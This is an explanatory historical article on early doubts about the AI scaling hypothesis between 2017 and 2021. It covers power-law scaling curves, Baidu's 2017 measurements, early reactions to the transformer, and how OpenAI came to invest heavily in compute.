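# Early skepticism toward the scaling hypothesis in AI research, 2017 to 2021

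## What the scaling hypothesis says and which parts of it were doubted

The scaling hypothesis is that making a suitable artificial neural network larger, and training it on more data with more computing power, keeps producing more capable behaviour without new basic ideas. Such networks are layered systems of adjustable numbers, and they underlie most current artificial intelligence. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at several companies measured how the errors of these networks fell as the networks grew. In the same period, the AI company OpenAI built the language models GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, with each successor more than ten times the size of the model before it. Many researchers expected the approach to stall. Others expected it to work but thought the result would be trivial, too expensive or harmful. These objections rest on different evidence, and a person could hold any one of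 them without the others.

### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

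Training uses the same procedure on text whose continuation is already known. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −ln p. For the sample model, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The average penalty over a large body of text is the loss, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and lower is better. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in twenty; at 2 nats it is about one in seven. After each batch of text, a method called gradient descent shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token, so the training material can be as large as the web. Researchers then measure the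 loss on text they kept out of training.

Predicting words can require other skills and knowledge. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" needs some arithmetic, and one that names the author of *A Room of One's Own* needs a fact about literature. It is harder to tell whether a model has learned the arithmetic itself or a shallow substitute that works on common cases, and critics raised this question throughout the period.

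A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all the models in this history are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer's parameter count is roughly twelve times the number of layers times the square of the width. The textbook's chapter *Transformers* calculates about 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Data means the number of tokens in the training text, and compute means the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated compute at six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the adjustments. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take about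 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or 1.4 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day.

Engineers call this bulk training on text pretraining. In 2018 the usual next step was fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. GPT-3 drew attention to few-shot prompting, which skips this extra training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the input, and the model continues the pattern. Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can help, which suggests that the examples work mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer.

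### One power law, drawn two ways

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. Usually it is a power law, in which error is proportional to scale raised to a small negative exponent. For example, if the exponent is −0.1, each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, which removes about 21% of the remaining error.

| Scale | Error | Fall since the previous row |
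|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | |
| 10 | 3.18 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

If you plot these figures on a sheet of paper one metre wide, with scale running evenly from zero to a million, the first four rows all land within a millimetre of the left edge. The error drops from 4 to 2 in that millimetre and from 2 to 1 over the rest of the metre. The curve looks steep at first and then almost flat, with the error falling by only 7% over the right-hand half of the sheet. Most people shown that chart would say progress had nearly stopped.

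On logarithmic axes, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the seven rows sit at equal intervals. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

$$\log(\text{error}) = \log 4 - 0.1 \times \log(\text{scale})$$

which is a straight line with a slope of −0.1. It shows no sign of flattening anywhere. Someone shown this chart would say that the method was working exactly as before, and would be right too. The charts answer different questions, one about how much a given addition of resources buys and the other about whether the trend has held.

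The straight line can make scaling look more efficient than it is. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that on OpenAI's 2020 chart the loss halves, from 6 to 3, while compute grows about a million times. The chart's axes are cut so that the line runs from corner to corner, so its slope on the page doesn't show how much compute each improvement takes. In the invented example, halving the error takes about a thousand times the scale, which is already a lot.

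There is also the matter of a floor. Some of any text is unpredictable in principle (the surname of a character who has just walked in, say), so loss cannot reach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is the scale, L∞ is the floor, α is the exponent written without its minus sign, and A sets the starting point. Only the part of the error above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage. If the invented model had a floor of 1.5, a millionfold increase in scale would bring its error to about 2.1, not 1.0. The floor is hard to estimate from measurements taken far above it, so people could reasonably disagree about how long the line would stay straight.

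Theory could not settle that disagreement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that researchers still do not know why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Anyone who extrapolated the trend beyond the largest model yet trained was relying on a pattern that nobody could derive. This was reasonable because the pattern had held over many orders of magnitude, but it was not foolish to doubt that it would continue.

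### From a curve to a claim about ability

The scaling hypothesis is about what a model can do, which can't be calculated from the loss that a scaling law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further improvements in loss would carry over to language tasks that people care about.

Part of the difficulty is that loss is an average over mostly easy tokens. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, gives an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3. One model guesses at random between "he" and "she", while another always matches the pronoun to the person named. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is about 0.7 nats). A tiny fall in loss could therefore reflect a real gain in ability, but it could just as well come from better recall of stock phrases, and the loss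 alone doesn't show which.

Branwen's essay also gives the two definitions that later writers most often borrow. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The weak scaling hypothesis is that people must still find the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece, though large amounts of compute help them search and each piece can be scaled up once found. Someone who held the weak version could therefore spend heavily on compute and still regard a giant text predictor as a detour from general intelligence. Branwen attributed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, but this was an outsider's reading of the laboratory's behaviour, and DeepMind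 had not published a position under that name.

In the arguments of 2017 to 2021, "scale" nearly always meant the scale of pretraining. This matters for judging those arguments in hindsight, because the sources of progress have since shifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models, with more data and compute in initial training, had driven most of the earlier gains, but that since January 2025 gains had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use.

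### Five claims that a skeptic could reject separately

"Scaling will not work" could mean the denial of any of the following:

1. Loss will keep falling as parameters, data and compute grow.
2. Lower loss will bring useful abilities.
3. The gains will repay the cost.
4. The path leads to general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can do.
5. Developers ought to build such models.

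The narrowest of these claims is that loss will keep falling as models grow. It is also the easiest to check, by training a larger model and comparing its loss with the value the trend predicts. A skeptic could accept every published measurement and still expect the trend to bend, because training text would run out or because loss was already near its lowest achievable value. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scaling law as a local description of the range measured, since the slope can differ between experimental regimes. A bend would be unsurprising on that view, though the view doesn't predict when it would happen.

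The link between loss and ability was looser, and it still is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. This is good evidence against predicting a particular ability from a loss curve, but weaker evidence against the ability arriving at all, because the irregular cases include tasks on which performance jumps suddenly as well as tasks on which larger models do worse. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss does track capability across changes of scale and architecture if the pretraining data stays the same. A skeptic in 2019 had neither finding, and could reasonably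 say that better prediction did not necessarily mean better answers.

Whether the gains repay the cost depends on prices and uses that the formula leaves out. A skeptic could accept the scaling laws completely and cite them as the objection, since halving the error for a thousandfold increase in resources is a poor return in most fields. Forethought describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but replies that income may rise much faster than accuracy, so a small technical gain could still pay for itself. Running a large model also costs money every time someone uses it. The survey *Foundations of GenIR* (2025) names that expense and the uncertain link between loss and practical measures as the main reasons researchers still disagree about scaling. It notes that early work on scaling laws left the expense out.

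The claim that scaling would produce general intelligence is much larger. A company could sell a very good text predictor at a profit even if the predictor lacked something that no amount of text would supply. Holders of the weak scaling hypothesis thought roughly this, as did researchers who wanted inductive bias, meaning assumptions built into a system's design to steer what it learns, such as rules of grammar. Branwen, who later accepted the strong version, had at first found the case for it too much like a magic trick, since many algorithms are universal in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. The claim about general intelligence also has no agreed test, unlike a forecast of loss, so a critic and an enthusiast could look at the same output in 2020 and each feel that it confirmed their view.

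The last claim is about what people should do, so benchmarks can't settle it. Someone could accept all the technical claims and oppose the models because of them, since a system that writes working code can also help write malware. Someone else could think the models shallow and object to the energy they use, or to the fact that only a few firms can afford them. Neither position is a prediction that scaling will fail. Critics did make such predictions alongside these objections, sometimes in the same paper, but a wrong prediction does not refute the moral objection that accompanied it.

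### Main events, 2017 to 2021

- **June 2017:** Google researchers publish the transformer.
- **December 2017:** Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, report power-law learning curves in several fields.
- **June 2018:** OpenAI releases GPT-1, with 117 million parameters.
- **October 2018:** Google researchers publish BERT, with 340 million.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, and at first withholds the full model.
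- **March 2019:** The computer scientist Richard Sutton publishes his essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- **January 2020:** Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI announces GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- **January 2021:** Google researchers describe the Switch Transformer, a sparse model (one that uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token) with 1.6 trillion.
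- **March 2021:** Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues publish their "stochastic parrots" paper on the risks of large language models.
- **December 2021:** DeepMind announces Gopher, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with 280 billion.

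## 2017 and 2018: the first measured scaling curves and their quiet reception

Most machine-learning researchers in 2017 would have agreed that more training data helps. For *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) asked several others in the field, who generally expected a much larger dataset to bring some gain, but with diminishing returns. How quickly the returns diminished was an open question until December 2017, when a team at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory measured it in four fields.

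### How Baidu measured the curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) began *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* by complaining that progress through better network designs depended on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a laboratory can simply get more data and compute. If error fell predictably as the training set grew, a company could work out the cost of an improvement before paying for it.

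The team tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they took a network design that had recently held the record, shuffled the training set and divided it into shards. Each shard was about twice the size of the one before, and the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. On each shard the team trained the network at many sizes and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

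The search over sizes matters because a network of fixed size stops improving beyond a certain amount of data. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860. Letting the network grow with the data avoids this limit, but the experiment then takes a lot of computation. The team used about 50 years of time on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which laboratories train most networks), and the longest runs took six weeks.

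In all four fields, the error followed a power law. The last column below shows what each exponent implies, assuming the error can keep falling toward zero.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 to −0.070 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | 225 times |
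| Recognising speech | −0.296 to −0.299 | 10 times |
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Theoretical expectation | −0.5 or −1 | 4 times or 2 times |

Hestness and colleagues reported an overall range of exponents from −0.07 to −0.35, with the loss on images at the steep end. The share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses fell with an exponent of −0.488, which is outside that range and close to the theoretical prediction.

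The theoretical figure of −0.5 comes from problems like estimating the bias of a coin. The typical error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses halve it. On real tasks, error fell much more slowly as data grew, and the team could not explain the exponents they found.

The team also found nothing that changed the exponents. Two quite different kinds of language model had almost the same exponent, as did two kinds of speech recogniser. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. On a flat curve, even a small drop in loss is equivalent to adding a lot of data, though many readers took the result as evidence against clever design. When the team switched the training algorithm for their character models, the loss fell by about 5% at every dataset size. At an exponent of −0.094, the same gain would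 otherwise take about 1.7 times as much text.

### Where the line begins and ends

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, a network does no better than guessing, and their image networks stayed there until they had roughly 25 pictures of each kind of object. In the power-law region, the error falls with each new example, following a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the irreducible-error region, the error levels out at a minimum, which wrong labels in the data can raise.

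The team had observed that last region only in toy problems, not in any of their real applications, so no one could tell from the curves how far away it was.

On the largest shards, however, the errors drifted above the line in translation and in other fields, and the figure of −0.128 is a projection from the best results. The team blamed imperfect tuning and networks that had run out of capacity. They checked this for the word models, and after more tuning the results settled on the line or just above it. That is decent evidence for their explanation in one field, but a skeptic could still reasonably have read the drift elsewhere as the start of a plateau.

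### What it costs to halve the error

The translation result shows how easily people could draw opposite conclusions from the same exponent. If error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.128, the multiple k that halves it satisfies

$$k^{-0.128} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad k = 2^{1/0.128} \approx 225$$

With the theoretical exponent of −0.5, halving the error would take four times as much data. Baidu's training set held 4.5 million pairs of sentences, and with the exponent Baidu measured, halving the error would have taken about a billion pairs. Halving it again would have taken more than 200 billion.

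Each doubling of the data removed about 8.5% of the remaining error, and the eighth doubling worked as well as the first. A pessimist could take such slow progress as nearly proof that the method was finished, while an optimist could point out that few research programmes can promise their funders such predictable gains. Hestness and colleagues told practitioners to expect predictable gains from scaling, but also warned that language models would "require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

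Compute had to grow even faster than the data, because the network had to grow too. For the word models, the best model size grew as the amount of data to the power of about 0.69, so ten times the data required about five times the parameters. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it would increase nearly fiftyfold.

Language had the worst exponents in the table, so someone deciding in 2017 where to spend money on scale would have had good reason to choose speech or images. But that ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the language models' exponents describe loss while those for speech and images mostly describe the share of wrong answers. Hestness and colleagues cautioned that exponents for different measures are not directly comparable. Text also needs no labels, so collecting a thousand times more of it was realistic, a practical advantage the exponents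 don't reflect.

### Google's larger datasets and larger models

Google had run into the same trade-off a few months earlier. Sun and colleagues pointed out that computer-vision researchers had kept enlarging their networks for five years while still training them on ImageNet, the same collection of about a million pictures. Google had an internal set of 300 million images labelled by software, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained a network on these images, then fine-tuned it for standard tasks.

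Training on about 250 times as many images raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%, and the score on a standard test of finding objects in pictures from 34.3 to 36.7. Sun and colleagues described the gain as logarithmic in the amount of data, with exponential increases in data bringing "modest performance improvements".

Hestness and colleagues found the logarithmic description curious. With every tenfold increase in data, a logarithmic curve adds the same number of points, while a power law removes the same percentage of the remaining error. Sun and colleagues had compared sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, and the two shapes are hard to tell apart over that thirtyfold range. Even so, the word "logarithmic" suggests that a method is running out of gains, while "power law" makes the same trend sound like a law of nature.

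Sun and colleagues thought their figures understated the effect of data. They had borrowed their training settings from work on a million images, and after two months on 50 GPUs they had completed only four of about ten planned passes through their dataset. The extra data also helped a larger network more, adding about 3 points on object detection with 152 layers and 1.9 with 50. An earlier group had trained on 100 million Flickr photographs and seen performance level off, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to that group's smaller networks.

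Later work supported them. The review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) found that network capacity had been the bottleneck in every such study it covered. In one of these, from 2018, Facebook researchers used Instagram pictures and found the same logarithmic gain. By the time of *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Google's collection had grown to nearly 3 billion images, and networks of the same size did better when trained on it.

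Google researchers working on language had also overcome an apparent limit. In January 2017, before the transformer existed, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described a layer made up of thousands of small networks called experts. For each word, a gating network selects only a handful of experts to use, so the model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word.

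On a collection of about 800 million words, the gains from enlarging the mixture-of-experts layer tailed off once it passed a billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues guessed that the text was too small for the model, so they built a set of 100 billion words from Google's news archive. The gains on this larger set continued up to 68 billion parameters, where perplexity was 39% lower than for an ordinary model using the same compute. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss was about 0.5 nats lower.

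At 137 billion parameters the results got worse, and the team could only suggest that the model had become too sparse. They still aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, which they said "should be possible by adding more hardware". These counts are not comparable with those of dense models such as GPT-3, since the 68-billion-parameter model used only 4 of its 65,536 experts at a time. But the experiment showed that a plateau can come from the dataset and disappear when the dataset grows. Sparse layers were later used in a different type of network, and *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes transformers with one in every second position.

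### First reactions to the transformer

The transformer, the network design that would later be scaled up the most, appeared in June 2017, half a year before Baidu's paper. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine oral history, several of the 19 current and former natural language processing researchers interviewed recalled being unimpressed by it.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, heard Jakob Uszkoreit present the transformer, which he had helped invent, at a Google workshop in New York. He stressed how little the design drew on knowledge of language, and Pavlick thought he was "almost trolling". Neural networks were already displacing older methods, and the academics in the room were inclined to push back. Pavlick said they left thinking, "This is all just hacks."

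That summer, R. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, was on a research team that considered whether to look into transformers. Everyone concluded that transformers would not last. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, missed the paper, and he still finds it so understated that readers could hardly have guessed its effect.

Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin thought the transformer was interesting but not a breakthrough. His student Nazneen Rajani remembers his reaction in their reading group as "Meh", while she and others felt they were looking at a turning point. Mooney still considers the transformer conceptually the wrong model of how to process language, but he says he failed to realise that such a model, trained on enough data, "could do amazing things".

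These are memories from eight years later, told by people who knew the outcome, and people tend to embellish stories about having missed something. Still, most of the speakers are admitting a mistake, which makes their general account believable. In that account, people judged a design by whether it reflected how language works. None of the speakers recalls considering a scaling curve, and the curves available at the end of 2017 would not have helped much, since Baidu had measured older kinds of network.

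Doubt about scale itself arose once transformers began to succeed. After Google released BERT in October 2018, Sam Bowman, then at New York University, often checked entries to a public leaderboard of language tests. He told Quanta Magazine that more and more of them were "old or simple ideas scaled up". Yet the people around him generally assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs.

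### Who read the Baidu paper

The Baidu paper's early readers were mostly people who ran AI projects. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, covered it in his weekly newsletter on 25 December 2017. In that issue, *Why Uber is betting on evolution*, Clark (2017) called the results rules of thumb and "the beginnings of a theory for deep learning". He thought they still needed experimental validation, because every application had its own exponent. He also took them as a sign that compute would become as strategically important as data.

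The most enthusiastic response was The Morning Paper's *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, a blog summary from March 2018. Its author, who credited Nathan Benaich's newsletter for the tip, called the study "really wonderful". He thought it could affect company strategy, because a firm could test designs cheaply on small datasets and then pay to scale up only the best one.

Although he admired the paper and had read it closely, he had also written that more data puts a project on an "exponential path of improvement". A reader objected in the comments that a power law is not exponential, and that with this one each addition of data brought a smaller improvement. The writer agreed at once and corrected the sentence.

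Two further notices of the paper came from that summary. KDnuggets, a site for data scientists, republished it in May 2018 as *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*. Aidoc, a medical-imaging company, mentioned it in a post titled *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, which suggests the company took the research as guidance on managing projects. So fewer people probably found the paper independently than the number of notices suggests.

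Baidu's researchers promoted the work in a similar spirit. In a Baidu Research post, they hoped to "spark a broader conversation" about speeding up deep learning, and listed debugging, data collection and system design among the uses. Hestness (2018) gave a talk at an industry conference that September, titled *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. He tied the curves to Baidu's speech and language systems, for which the laboratory wanted more data and compute. He added that training time stayed roughly constant as models grew, because larger models needed fewer steps. *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, a related paper by Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, gave guidelines for training larger models faster.

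According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), the laboratory's success set off turf battles inside Baidu, and interference from powerful figures in China eventually drove many of the laboratory's researchers away. This had begun before the scaling paper came out.

The paper's authors have since talked more about its influence than its neglect. According to Joel Hestness's profile on the TWIML podcast's website, the Baidu work was the first to demonstrate predictable scaling laws for modern deep learning and started the trend of studying them. Hestness and his colleagues made a narrower claim in the 2017 paper. They cited earlier power-law results in single fields, including one from 2001, and presented their own as the first across a broad range of fields.

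Greg Diamos, who led the group, now calls the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and the most amazing thing he has seen in his life. The paper's language is much more restrained. In a 2024 podcast interview, Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, he traced the discovery to a colleague, Jesse Engel, whose experiments on a speech system had produced a suspiciously tidy plot. He said the group then tried for about a year to disprove the result and failed. He misdates the paper to 2016, and he says that a theoretical explanation exists, although researchers have not settled on one.

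Diamos singled out one colleague, Dario Amodei, as having "really got it". Amodei had joined Baidu in November 2014, and he told Big Technology that the "very smooth trends" in the speech results had a big impact on him. He left before the scaling paper was written, is not among its nine authors, and joined OpenAI in 2016. Baidu had already published the speech results, but with Amodei OpenAI gained someone who had watched the trend appear. He joined about a year before Baidu showed that the trend held in other fields too.

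## 2017 to 2019: how OpenAI came to spend on compute

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. At first they worried mainly about hiring, and they did not believe that large computers mattered most. In February 2016 Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, wrote that teaching machines concepts didn't sound "super hard". Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder with the strongest research record, replied that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but no one could tell. He thought large clusters were worth having, though they played "a less important role" than talented people. In July 2017 he asked for more than eight times as many GPUs.

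These emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its turn to profit. OpenAI (2024) released many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, but it chose them to defend itself, and some passages are blacked out. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, but weaker evidence of what else they were thinking. Trial testimony and interviews from 2023 onward need more caution, because the speakers knew how the spending on compute had turned out and some had a lot of money at stake in how the story was told.

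### The change of mind in 2017

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an update that began with compute. He explained that until recently a big cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments but not finish a big one sooner, so an academic group could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of GPUs, which allowed experiments 100 times larger than one machine could handle in a similar time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was "not a constraint".

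A month later Sutskever made a longer case in an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He wrote that the previous five years had shown that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks "were right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, but he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for AGI.

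He thought hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and compared it to a particle accelerator, without which no amount of cleverness would reveal how the universe works. He thought several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system that had learned to count could use that knowledge to learn multiplication. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they could run the experiments. In Branwen's terms, this view is much closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one.

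The same email included forecasts that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of August. Neither happened. A skeptic reading the email in 2017 would have had good reason to discount the rest of it.

### Dota 2, the sentiment neuron and GPT-1

Most of the evidence in those emails came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI's program learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), practising against copies of itself. In June 2017 it was learning only a one-against-one version, and each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever reported that more compute improved performance. In July he said that every extra day of training made the program stronger and harder to exploit,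 although opponents could still beat it by "playing weirdly".

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's Dota 2 bot beat top professionals at the one-against-one game. Musk wrote that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." Altman, another co-founder and later chief executive, testified in 2026 that the world had reacted less than he thought it should have, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, an Associated Press report on the trial. Sutskever testified that the win had started the discussion about a for-profit company, because progress required "a big computer".

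In the five-player version of Dota, OpenAI's team of programs lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to eight times as much training compute, but its engineers had also kept altering the network during those months, so this was not a controlled comparison. The win also came a month after the restructuring, too late to have influenced it. Dota was an unusually favourable case because a program that plays itself produces its own training data, so more compute automatically means more experience, which nobody could assume was true for language or robots.

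The sentiment neuron cost much less to discover. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported training a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, though the network had been trained without sentiment labels. A simple classifier added to the network beat the best published result on a standard test of film-review sentences. The experiment suggested that a network could learn something about meaning as a by-product of prediction. Sutskever's two updates that summer don't mention it in the parts OpenAI released.

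In June 2018, GPT-1 extended the idea to a transformer and a wider range of tasks. After pretraining on about 7,000 unpublished books and fine-tuning on each task, it set records on 9 of the 12 datasets OpenAI tried. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, recalled in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that GPT-1 convinced him about language. He said a model that predicted text well was "halfway to everywhere", because a little fine-tuning could adapt it to many other uses.

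These results used very different amounts of compute. The sentiment-neuron figure in the table is an estimate based on four GPUs running for a month at a third of their peak speed. The other figures are published estimates.

| System | Date | Training compute, petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 2012 | 0.006 |
| Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser | 2015 | 0.3 |
| Sentiment neuron | April 2017 | 0.4 |
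| The original transformer | June 2017 | 0.09 |
| AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program | October 2017 | 1,860 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1 |
| OpenAI's five-player Dota team | April 2019 | 800 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 |

In 2018, OpenAI had experience spending heavily on a game, Dota, but its evidence on language came only from small experiments. Someone could have accepted everything OpenAI had learned from Dota and still doubted that a language model was worth the same budget.

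### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei has given the most general version of the internal argument, but only in recollections. He told Patel in 2023 that he had at first assumed the smooth trends he saw at Baidu were specific to speech. Just before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Between then and 2017 he saw the same patterns in Dota and robotics. Others saw robotics as a counterexample because data was scarce, but he thought the trend held within the data available.

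He says he put the argument into an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it in 2026, in Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, clever techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of compute;
- the quantity of data;
- its quality and breadth;
- the length of training;
- an objective that can keep rewarding improvement at any scale;
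- two further items, both to do with keeping the calculations numerically stable.

This goes further than Sutskever's email, in which he wrote that there were ideas still to be found. It is also more careful than its name suggests, since compute is only one of the seven items. Amodei stressed the breadth of the data. He said that the books GPT-1 was trained on were a narrow sample of text, and that improvement on that sample did not carry over well to other kinds of text.

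The date of Amodei's document is uncertain. He said in 2026 that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, which would date it to the middle of 2018. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said his group recognized scaling in 2019 and 2020. He may have meant a general belief about compute when he gave the earlier dates and the measured curves for language models when he gave the later ones. Either way, the document is weak evidence about who persuaded whom in the summer of 2017, when Sutskever was already asking for the GPUs.

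Amodei was less confident at the time than later accounts suggest. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought it was "a 50/50 thing", though much more likely than other people believed. Even after GPT-3, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than scaling further.

### "AI and Compute" and the replies

In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published part of the case on OpenAI's website. Their analysis, "AI and Compute", plotted the compute used to train well-known models from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at 33% of their peak. For AlexNet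 the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough to show such a steep trend.

Compute had grown by a factor of 300,000 in a little over five years, doubling every 3.4 months (early readers quoted 3.5). Better chips explained some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. According to a later addendum, the doubling time had been about two years between 1959 and 2012.

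The trend had limits as evidence. Amodei and Hernandez had picked results that used a lot of compute for their time. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a later study with a much larger dataset, noted that they had only about 15 data points. Their chart also measured compute but not performance. They wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many areas, but acknowledged that it sometimes only exposes the faults of current algorithms. In an appendix, they listed important results that had needed little compute, including the transformer.

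They expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, was more confident, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last five more years using proven technology.

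Ryan Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the bill that July. As Carey (2018) explained in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, the largest experiments were growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The rates he states actually give 1.05 to 1.3, which brings the end slightly closer.) He put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, so the time left before spending hit a given ceiling was

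$$\text{years left} = (1.1\ \text{to}\ 1.4) \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{ceiling}}{\$10\ \text{million}}\right)$$

A company willing to spend $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Google or Amazon, could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government spending 1% of American GDP could keep up for 5 or 6 years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper might add another 3 or 4 years. Carey called these upper bounds, since the trend could stop sooner if the research proved less useful than people hoped.

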